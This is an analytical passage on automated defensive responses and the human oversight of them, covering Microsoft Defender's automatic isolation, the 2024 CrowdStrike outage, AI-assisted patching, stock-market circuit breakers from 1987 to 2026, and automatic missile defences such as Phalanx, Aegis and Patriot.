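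Defender's automatic layer made between 74% and 100% of the recorded blocks in seven of the eight trials, and rules that the agents had switched on made the rest. The eighth trial had only seven blocks. One of the rules, meant to stop password theft, fired 55 times during 370 attempts to steal passwords. The researchers found that it was triggered mostly by ordinary Windows processes rather than the attacker's tools.

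Defender contained essentially one account, the one the attack tool used to get its first foothold. It did not contain the others the tool used, including administrator accounts. Repeated attempts from one locked-out account can produce hundreds of blocks, so a large number of blocks does not mean that Defender stopped the attack. In most trials, Defender detected more than 95% of the recorded events but prevented fewer than 5% of them.

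Its behaviour also changed without any change of settings. In a test attack on 18 May, the automatic layer blocked 111 actions. Two days later, on the same network, it blocked 991. New kinds of blocking also appeared in the records, which suggests that Microsoft had updated the service. Leftover alerts from earlier attacks may explain part of the rise, because Defender treats a machine with many open alerts as riskier. After the researchers began clearing old alerts between runs, the starting figures were much lower.

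In some early runs, Defender isolated machines and contained accounts so thoroughly that the attack tool achieved almost nothing, and the researchers cleared the alerts so later tests could proceed. They also disabled Defender's cloud-based protection, since Microsoft changes it independently. Both decisions make sense for a controlled experiment, but they probably made Defender look weaker than it would be in normal use, which makes the results hard to apply to a working company. The study did not test the 99% figure or measure the time to isolation.

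Earlier studies that Prinos and Brush review also suggest that security products often miss attacks. In 2021 Karantzas and Patsakis ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial products. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. In 2024 Virkud and colleagues found that the detection rules of three other vendors covered only about half of a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Products have changed since 2021, and neither study included tests of automatic isolation.

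### What isolation costs when the alarm is real

Even a correct isolation stops someone from working. Windows shows the user a notice that the device is off the network, but other systems show none, so the user may think the internet is down and call the help desk.

Reconnecting an isolated device is usually easy, but Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists several exceptions. Devices whose traffic goes through a web proxy (an intermediary server) may not recover from full isolation. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN can also lose contact with Defender. If an isolated machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release, but the script works only on certain versions of Windows and expires after three days. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them, which is one reason it makes sense that automatic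 isolation is limited to workstations. A company can rely on isolation being reversible only if it has checked that its own network allows the reversal.

Other software can also undo a response too early. Some companies run a program that regularly makes sure every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could reopen an account that Defender had just locked because an attacker was using it.

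Isolating a whole company does much more damage. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its computer systems after hackers broke in at the end of August 2025. People, not an automated system, ordered the shutdown as a precaution. Its factories stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the incident cost the British economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

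That estimate covers both the attack and the shutdown, so it overstates the cost of isolation alone. Some of the loss would have happened anyway, and it might have been larger if the hackers had been able to continue. But the estimate gives an idea of what a false alarm could cost if a machine were allowed to disconnect a carmaker. Spread evenly over five weeks, £1.9 billion is roughly £50 million a day. Even if staff recognised the mistake on the first day, restarting factories and reassuring suppliers would take longer than reconnecting a laptop.

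Dividing a network into segments, as the Co-op had done, lets defenders cut off a smaller part of it at a time. A mistake then does less harm, which makes it safer to let a machine decide.

Some responses are smaller still, such as deleting text from a user's clipboard. In ClickFix attacks, a web page shows a fake error message or security check to persuade the user to copy a command and run it. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that these attacks made up 12.8% of the intrusions that Defender observed in the year to June 2026. Defender now checks for malicious commands copied from web pages and can delete them before the user pastes them. If it deletes the wrong text, the user has to copy it again or, at worst, ask for help, so Defender can reasonably act on weak evidence.

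### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software can cause widespread damage without isolating anything. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file meant to help its software recognise a newly observed attack technique. The file was faulty and crashed Windows computers that loaded it. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at many companies that provide critical services.

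CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Its analysis, published that August, traced the crash to the new file, which made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data when the program had supplied only 20. The software then tried to read memory that it should not have touched. The tool that should have caught the error before release was also faulty. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent small detection files like this one to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new techniques.

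The company then added tests for these files, began sending new ones to a small group of machines before the rest, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It also made the program check how much data it has before reading it.

Releasing updates in stages is slightly slower but much safer. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and engineers could have stopped the release there. The other 99% would have waited longer for protection. An hour's wait matters little for most new attack techniques, but it could matter a great deal if an attack were spreading from company to company. A vendor could reasonably keep a faster procedure for such emergencies, although that is when people are most likely to skip tests.

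Customers often test new defences much more slowly than vendors release them. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises companies to run new blocking rules in audit mode for 30 days before enforcing them, to find out which of their own programs the rules would break. This works for rules that the customer switches on, but not for changes that a vendor makes to its own service, like those that seem to have altered Defender's behaviour within two days in the laboratory.

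Another remedy is to make a faulty update less harmful. CrowdStrike's software ran in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single failure can crash the whole computer. In November 2026 Microsoft made generally available a platform, which CrowdStrike and other companies had worked on, that lets security companies move critical protections out of the kernel. A faulty file should then be more likely to crash only the security program, leaving the computer running with less protection until someone fixes the program.

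### Patching as a second way to close the gap

Isolation begins after an intruder has got in. A patch can prevent the intrusion by repairing the flaw that an intruder would use, and the defender can install it without waiting for a warning. But attackers can study a patch to find the flaw, then attack computers that don't have the patch yet. Defenders therefore need to install patches quickly, just as they need to respond quickly to alerts.

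Organizations are often slow to install security patches. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) reports that 38% of the critical exposures addressed by its monthly updates remain unpatched for more than five days. OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026) reports that, in a sample of companies Microsoft examined in August 2026, fewer than half of devices had the latest patch after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four. Microsoft warned, citing research by Anthropic, that AI could help an attacker turn a patch into a working attack within hours. In that case, even a company that took only five days to install a patch would be exposed for most of that time.

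Automation could speed up both writing and installing patches. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams found 54 flaws, also tested whether AI systems could write repairs. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source software, and the teams' systems patched 43 of them (68%), according to DARPA's results from August 2025. The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 real flaws.

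These results show that a machine can sometimes repair a flaw in less than an hour for the price of a few hours of an engineer's time. The contest's tests checked whether a patch stopped the attack and left the program working, but they couldn't cover every way companies use a program, so the patches weren't necessarily ready to install everywhere. A patch that passed might still break an old accounting system that depends on the flawed behaviour.

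Microsoft uses AI to help write patches, but engineers check the code and people make the final decision, according to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*. The company fixed more than 1,100 Windows vulnerabilities in October 2026 and uses more than 100 AI agents to search its code, with several models debating each finding to weed out false alarms. Reviewing a patch takes time, but defenders often have more time for it than they do during an intrusion, because attackers can't yet exploit a flaw that only the defender knows about. Speed becomes important when the patch comes out, or earlier if attackers have also found the flaw.

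Installing updates is harder to speed up, because each company has different software and has to restart its machines. Microsoft's automatic service takes about a week to update most of a customer's computers and forces a restart on the eleventh day. A shorter schedule would give attackers less time to exploit computers that haven't been updated, but it would also leave less time to notice that an update was crashing machines.

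Temporary restrictions can protect a computer until a flaw is patched. In November 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a Defender feature that applies them. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) explains that the feature can limit network connections or permissions so that attackers can't reach the flaw, and that it removes the restrictions once the patch is in place. Before an attack, an AI agent proposes restrictions and simulates their effects using 90 days of the customer's real activity, and an administrator must approve them. During an attack, Defender can apply restrictions by itself, and administrators can reverse them afterwards.

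This arrangement uses human judgement when there is time for it and automation otherwise. It depends on how well past activity predicts what a company will need. For example, a program that runs only once a year to close the annual accounts may not appear in 90 days of records. A restriction could then pass the simulation and still block the program when the company needs it.

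## Automatic trading halts

In a financial market, an automatic response can worsen the danger that triggered it, whereas isolating a laptop doesn't make the intruder stronger. The usual way to protect savings from a falling market is to sell, which makes prices fall further. The best-known example comes from the crash of October 1987.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance was a set of trading rules that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. Under these rules, they sold index futures as share prices fell. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so an investor who has sold one gains when the index falls, which offsets part of the loss on their shares.

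Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants never to drop below $80 million. In a simple version of the rule, it keeps four times the difference exposed to the share market. The difference starts at $20 million, so the fund has $80 million at risk. If shares fall by 10%, it loses $8 million and the difference shrinks to $12 million. The rule now allows only $48 million at risk, but the fund still has $72 million at risk, so it sells futures worth $24 million, a third of its exposure. Another 10% fall would make it cut its remaining exposure by a third again.

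The rule works for one fund as long as other people are willing to buy, but it fails when many funds follow it at once, because each fund's sales lower the price that the others are watching.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, traced the start of the decline to bad trade figures and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover candidates. That first fall set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. On the 19th, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other traders guessed that the insurers would have to sell more, so they sold first. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap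 futures and sold shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

The insurers had assumed they could always sell without moving the price much. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". Only 3% of American publicly traded shares changed hands in the four trading days ending on the 19th, yet the Dow lost 31%.

How much portfolio insurance contributed to the October 1987 crash is still uncertain. The economist Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned its influence. Markets crashed around the world that month, and an American hedging technique can't easily explain all of those crashes. The task force also had only 60 days to investigate. But even if portfolio insurance wasn't the main cause, the task force still had reason to recommend a remedy, because any large group that sells automatically as prices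 fall could have a similar effect.

The remedy was the *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. According to Kodres, the reasoning was that a pause would give people time to think and might calm a panic. It was expected only to stop prices from overshooting, not to change their direction. The halt had to cover shares and futures together, because traders shut out of one market would move to the other. A halt would also give clearing houses, which guarantee that trades are paid for, time to check whether their members could pay. In 1987, fear that a clearing house might fail had led some dealers to cut back their trading, which left even fewer buyers.

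### How far prices should fall first

The trigger level was controversial from the start. In May 1988 a working group appointed by President Reagan proposed halting trading when the Dow fell 250 points, roughly 12% at the time. Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's task force, thought this was far too late. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, that he would prefer a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, so that halts became routine. A month later Gould (1988), a Treasury official, argued that narrow limits that shut the market frequently would be self-defeating, because prices have to be able to adjust.

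The dispute is over false alarms and missed attacks, and the exchanges went on to make both errors. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), by an analyst at the American stock exchange IEX, reports that exchanges introduced the first rule in 1988 and did not use it for nine years. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 554 points, passing both thresholds, and the market closed early. A fall of 508 points had been a catastrophe in 1987, but the index had risen so much since then that 554 points was only 7.2%. Most people agreed afterwards that the halt had been unnecessary. The thresholds were fixed in points, so they became easier to trigger as the index rose, much as a classifier's fixed cut-off stops working when conditions change.

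The exchanges then raised the first threshold to a 10% fall. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2% within the day, mostly in a few minutes, so the breaker did not trigger. This time most people thought it should have.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at two American regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, reconstructed the day of the flash crash second by second in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary.

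Markets were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, it had used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

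High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were probably the first buyers. They don't like to hold many contracts for long, so they soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised trading volume sharply, so the fund's program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, a program with a 9% target would try to sell 9,000 in the next, or 18,000 if the same contracts changed hands twice as often. The program used volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from traders passing on contracts they didn't want.

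Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, starting a cascade. The safeguard acts when carrying out the waiting stop-loss orders would push the price outside a permitted range, so it can stop trading before the cascade happens. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, according to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, but the exchange carried none of them out.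 The last plunge took 15 seconds, too little time for an official to notice the problem, judge it and order a halt.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price stopped falling. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the price rose more than 40 points, nearly 4%, in the next three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices climbed, so the recovery didn't depend on the program stopping.

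Share trading had no such pause, and matters got worse there for several more minutes. Many trading firms' own systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but so many firms stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. That evening the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

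Automatic pauses probably helped one market and harmed the other on the same afternoon. The exchange's pause applied to everybody, and buyers could return together when it ended. When a single firm pauses, the market stays open with one fewer buyer.

The evidence for the five-second pause is strong, but it comes from a single afternoon. The safeguard acts when prices are plunging, so it will often act near the bottom, and some rebound might have come anyway. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used individual account records and concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse. They recommended more use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings. Their work isn't entirely independent confirmation, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of it. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants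 doubted that the fund's sale was the cause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that advised the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short if traders had important news to digest.

### The American rules

The crash led to two kinds of halt. The first covers the whole market. Its thresholds date from 2013 and are based on falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts all share trading for 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

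The second covers single shares. Regulators began in June 2010 with a five-minute pause for any large company's share whose price had moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced it with a system of price bands called limit up-limit down. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) gives the bands for most shares as 5% or 10% either side of the price over the last five minutes' trading. Exchanges don't carry out trades outside the band, which prevents sales at a penny without stopping trade at sensible prices. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with recent prices, a share can still fall a long way over a day if it falls gradually.

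### China's four days

In 2015 the CSI 300, China's main index of large companies, lost 45% in three months. On 1 January 2016 regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker. If the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7% it would stop for the day.

The first trading day was Monday 4 January. The index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. By 1:33 it had fallen 7%, and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January the index had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day at 9:58, after about 13 minutes of trading in total. That evening the regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10%.

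China's thresholds were lower than the American ones and much closer together, as the table shows. The table also includes South Korea, whose exchange used its circuit breaker unusually often in 2026.

| Rule | First halt | Second halt | Market closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2013 | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall |
| China, January 2016 | 5% move, 15 minutes | none | 7% move |
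| South Korea, 2026 | 8% fall lasting a minute, 20 minutes | 15% fall, 20 minutes | 20% fall |

After an American halt at 7%, prices have to fall another six percentage points before trading stops again. In China, the first halt came at 5% and a fall of two more points closed the market, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. Moves of 5% weren't rare there either. In 2015, the index spent about 1,770 minutes, roughly 3% of the year's trading time, at least 5% away from the previous close.

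### The magnet effect

Many people blamed the breaker itself for the falls. The *magnet effect* is the tendency of prices to speed towards a halt threshold because traders rush to act before the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994 with two trading periods. Some traders in the model have to trade, for example because they need cash. They normally spread their orders over both periods, because a large order moves the price against them. If there is a breaker and the price is close to the threshold, they bring their trades forward in case they can't trade later. This makes prices more variable and a halt more likely.

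A simplified calculation shows the size of the incentive. A trader must sell Q shares and sells x of them now and the rest later. Selling a quantity q at once costs the trader λq² in lower prices, where λ measures how sensitive the price is. With probability π the market halts before the second sale. The trader is then stuck with the unsold shares, and suppose that each of them costs as much as the last share would in a sale of all Q at once, which is 2λQ. The expected cost is:

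λx² + (1 − π) × λ(Q − x)² + π × 2λQ × (Q − x)

The value of x that makes this smallest is:

x = Q / (2 − π)

If a halt is impossible, the trader sells half the shares now. If the chance of a halt is 50%, the trader sells two-thirds now, and if it is 90%, about 91%. Each trader who sells sooner pushes the price nearer to the halt threshold, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else, who then sell sooner too. The calculation doesn't include the trader's view of what the shares are worth, so a trader who expects prices to recover by the afternoon could still sell early.

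*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2019) reaches a similar result with a different model. Investors in the model disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. An investor can't reduce a losing position during a halt, so the optimists have to sell what they bought with borrowed money before trading stops. The only buyers are the pessimists, who pay less. The approach of a halt therefore lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The effect can be strong even when the pessimists own little of the market, because prices have further to fall when optimists have been setting them.

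In other models, halts can help. Sifat and Mohamad describe one by Greenwald and Stein in which well-informed buyers stay away from a panicking market because they don't know what price they will get when their order goes through. A halt reduces that uncertainty and can bring them back. Whether a breaker helps therefore depends largely on whether the sellers it frightens into acting early outnumber the buyers it reassures, which is an empirical question.

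Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, examined more than 30 million observations of trades in individual Chinese companies around the country's four halts. They found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared a threshold, even after allowing for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling. The effect was stronger near the 7% threshold, which closed the market for the day, than near the 5% threshold, which stopped trading for 15 minutes. The theory predicts this difference because being locked in overnight is worse for traders than being locked in for 15 minutes.

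Jian, Zhu and colleagues (*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*) used second-by-second futures prices and found that sudden jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index approached the threshold. Ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price movement would be downwards stayed about the same. Traders demanded more immediate sales, while the number of offers waiting to meet them barely changed. In a control period without a breaker, the index moved far enough to have caused a halt if the rule had existed, but getting closer to that level made no significant difference to the chance of a jump.

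That comparison is useful because breakers act only on days when prices fall fast, so without it a researcher can easily conclude that a halt caused the fall that triggered it. However, only two days with halts were available, and the studies disagree about whether prices generally became more likely to fall near a threshold or only more likely to jump. The studies covered different markets, which may explain the disagreement.

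Another analysis found no magnet effect between 5% and 7%, but it used index data from 2015, when there was no breaker to make traders rush to sell. Its result therefore shows only that Chinese prices didn't naturally slide from one level to the other. If anything, this makes the slides of January 2016 look more like an effect of the rule.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judged the halts a failure, finding that they made prices adjust more slowly to information and added to volatility. They stress that individual investors dominate Chinese share trading, so their findings may apply less well to markets where professionals do most of the trading.

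### March 2020

As investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic, the American circuit breaker halted trading four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold.

On 9 March the halt came late because the official index partly relied on old prices. The index uses the latest price of each company's shares, or the previous day's closing price if the company hasn't traded yet. Some shares on the New York Stock Exchange take minutes to open because people help to run the opening auction, so the index started the day down only 3.6%. IEX calculated that an index based on up-to-date values would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. The actual halt came more than four minutes later, at 9:34:13, as soon as the official index included enough of the morning's prices.

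The halt then ran smoothly, although one exchange matched a small trade 60 milliseconds after another exchange had stopped trading. Exchanges kept accepting orders without carrying them out, then reopened with an auction that matched them at a single price. Some traders' programs were evidently ready for a halt, even though the last one was more than 22 years earlier.

Kodres thought that prices appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, which suggested some magnet effect, but she acknowledged that it was hard to know how they would have moved otherwise. She also quoted the New York Stock Exchange, which reported that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. On 16 March it later fell almost twice as far. The exchange's article was not a neutral source, because it was contributed by Brady and Robert Glauber, who had directed the staff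 of the 1988 task force. Prices could also have stayed near 7% either because the halt calmed the market or because it had pulled them down to a level that they wouldn't otherwise have reached.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* provides a more careful test by applying difference-in-differences to records of individual trades. This method compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group, so that changes common to both drop out. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider than they would have been without a halt. But trading volume rose, and purchases increased especially for the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

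The increase in buying matters most because a halt is supposed to give buyers time to arrive. The American market never reached its 13% threshold that month, while China's market did reach its second threshold, but the American threshold was much further from the first. This evidence doesn't show that a 15-minute halt works better than a shorter one.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea halted trading on its main share index, the Kospi, six times before 2026. *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026), on the news page of the broker India Infoline, counted six more halts by 7 July. *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 6 November the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year. The halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes into the session, after technology shares had fallen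 on Wall Street.

The Korean exchange also has a milder response, called a sidecar, which suspends computerised program trading for five minutes when index futures fall sharply, while other trading continues. On 4 March the exchange activated a sidecar at 9:06 but still had to halt the whole Kospi at 11:19, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. The index was down as much as 12.65% that day, so selling almost certainly continued after the halt. On 15 October the market reopened after a similar halt and closed down 7.57%, slightly less than the fall that triggers a halt, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026).

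These are news reports, and the outcomes of two days prove little either way. The frequency of the halts is more interesting, because Kirby wanted halts to become routine so that traders would get used to them, and Korean traders have now had plenty of practice. Practice might weaken the magnet effect, because traders learn that the market does reopen, or strengthen it, because they learn to sell before the halt. Comparing the year's early and late halts could help show which.

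### Buying time for people

A trading halt gives people more time to make a decision, whereas most automatic defences save time by replacing one. The machine stops trading whether a fall is a panic or a reasonable reaction to bad news, and lets people work out which it is. The length of the pause depends on who needs the time. Five seconds was enough for programs to reset in 2010, but IEX's analyst remarked that long halts "are designed for humans", since computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction. He saw signs that people used the time on 9 March 2020, such as many orders being cancelled together for no visible reason, though he couldn't be sure.

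An unnecessary halt does little harm, because it is short and ends by itself. C is therefore small in the earlier decision rule, and a rough signal like a 7% fall can be enough to trigger a halt. Halts can still cause problems. Someone who needs cash has to wait, and prices can diverge in markets that stay open. UA.News points out that American funds holding Korean shares may go on trading while Seoul is closed, at prices that no longer match the value of the shares. A trader might also push prices towards a threshold on purpose.

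Halts work only because exchanges have authority over everyone who trades on them. An exchange stops all buyers and sellers at the same moment, so nobody can gain by continuing to trade there. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010. Most traders, even frightened ones, want the market to keep functioning.

A defender facing an enemy has none of these advantages. The enemy doesn't obey the defender's rules, and no exchange has authority over two hostile armies or their machines. A defender that pauses alone is like the trading firms that switched off their systems in 2010, except that the other side is trying to exploit its absence.

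Defenders can partly copy a trading halt where they control the ground an attack has to cross. The Co-op's pause in one zone of its network also silenced the intruders' software there, which gave staff time to rebuild, but it didn't restrict the criminals anywhere else. An air-defence crew has even less control. It can't make an incoming missile wait, so any time it spends thinking reduces the time it has left to shoot.

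## Missile defences that fire without a human order

An air-defence crew may have only a few seconds to think. Since about 1980, navies and armies have used weapons that can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and fire at it without a human order.

### Why close defence came first

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves so that the horizon hides them. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second it takes about 30.

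The last defence on many warships is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second. It can reliably hit a missile only within about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. If an officer took that long to approve the shot, the missile would already have hit the ship. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea, American officials told CNN.

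An incoming missile is also easy to describe in a rule. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship, just above the sea, at nearly the speed of sound. As long as friendly aircraft keep clear, a simple trigger based on speed and course should give few false alarms. The missile has nobody on board, and the bullets fall into the sea within a few kilometres. In the earlier decision rule, C is small because a mistake usually wastes some ammunition, and L is large because a missed attack can kill much of the crew. It therefore makes sense to fire even on weak evidence.

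Mistakes can still kill people near the ship. In an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, fired again at the falling wreckage and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

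Keeping the gun on standby is dangerous too. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and could not fire. It might not have had a clear shot anyway, because it was at the stern and the missiles came from ahead.

### What the crew sets in advance

Phalanx uses its own radars to measure the speed and course of each object. In automatic mode, its computer aims and fires at any object that meets the criteria. It tracks both the target and its own bullets to correct its aim, and stops firing when the target is gone. It doesn't check for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send. The crew chooses the mode, and a sailor can press a hold-fire button.

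Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, also controls longer-range missiles. *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes how officers write if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", before a mission. The rules cover such things as an object's speed, altitude, direction and identity. In most settings a person decides whether to fire. In the most automatic setting, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that matches a rule unless someone intervenes, for example by turning a key that cuts the firing circuit.

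The ground-based Patriot system protects bases and cities. Its software classifies each object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat, mainly from the object's speed, altitude and flight path. Crews normally use automatic fire only against missiles, which leave less time to respond than aircraft do.

| System | What the crew sets in advance | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
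| Phalanx | Manual or automatic mode, and the limits for a threat | Order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Rules about which objects to attack, and how automatically | Veto a target, or turn the key that prevents firing |
| Patriot | Classification criteria, automatic or semi-automatic mode, and whether launchers are on standby | Stop further launches, and sometimes destroy an interceptor in flight |

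These are all cases of pre-delegation. Supervisors on the loop can stop the weapon, but people exercise most of the judgement beforehand, when they write the rules for firing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that because these systems follow fixed rules, engineers can trace why they fired.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department's main rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all count in their automatic modes.

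Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The directive exempts weapons that attack objects rather than people in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends so many missiles at once that defenders can't deal with them individually. The exemption covers weapons defending staffed bases and crewed vehicles and ships, but only if an operator supervises the weapon.

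Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is hard to do with Phalanx because its bursts last only seconds. The directive also acknowledges that some risk of mistakes is unavoidable unless the weapon never fires.

The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, according to Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to report such waivers.

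The 2023 rules were still in force in June 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update them by 3 September and review them every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, so a new version may since have replaced the 2023 text.

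Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Gallego's concern about friendly fire has a precedent in the 2003 Iraq war.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The plane matched the software's criteria for such a missile, and its system for identifying itself as friendly wasn't working. The battery also lacked its usual communications, so its crew couldn't easily check with other units.

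According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training concentrated on general threats rather than on those likely in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The classification was implausible because Iraq's air force was barely flying, but the classification criteria were not specific to Iraq.

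Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing John Hawley, gives a shorter time of less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The two accounts may measure from different moments. The difference matters for any rule about decision time, because a crew could ask questions if it had a minute but would have almost no time to do so in ten seconds.

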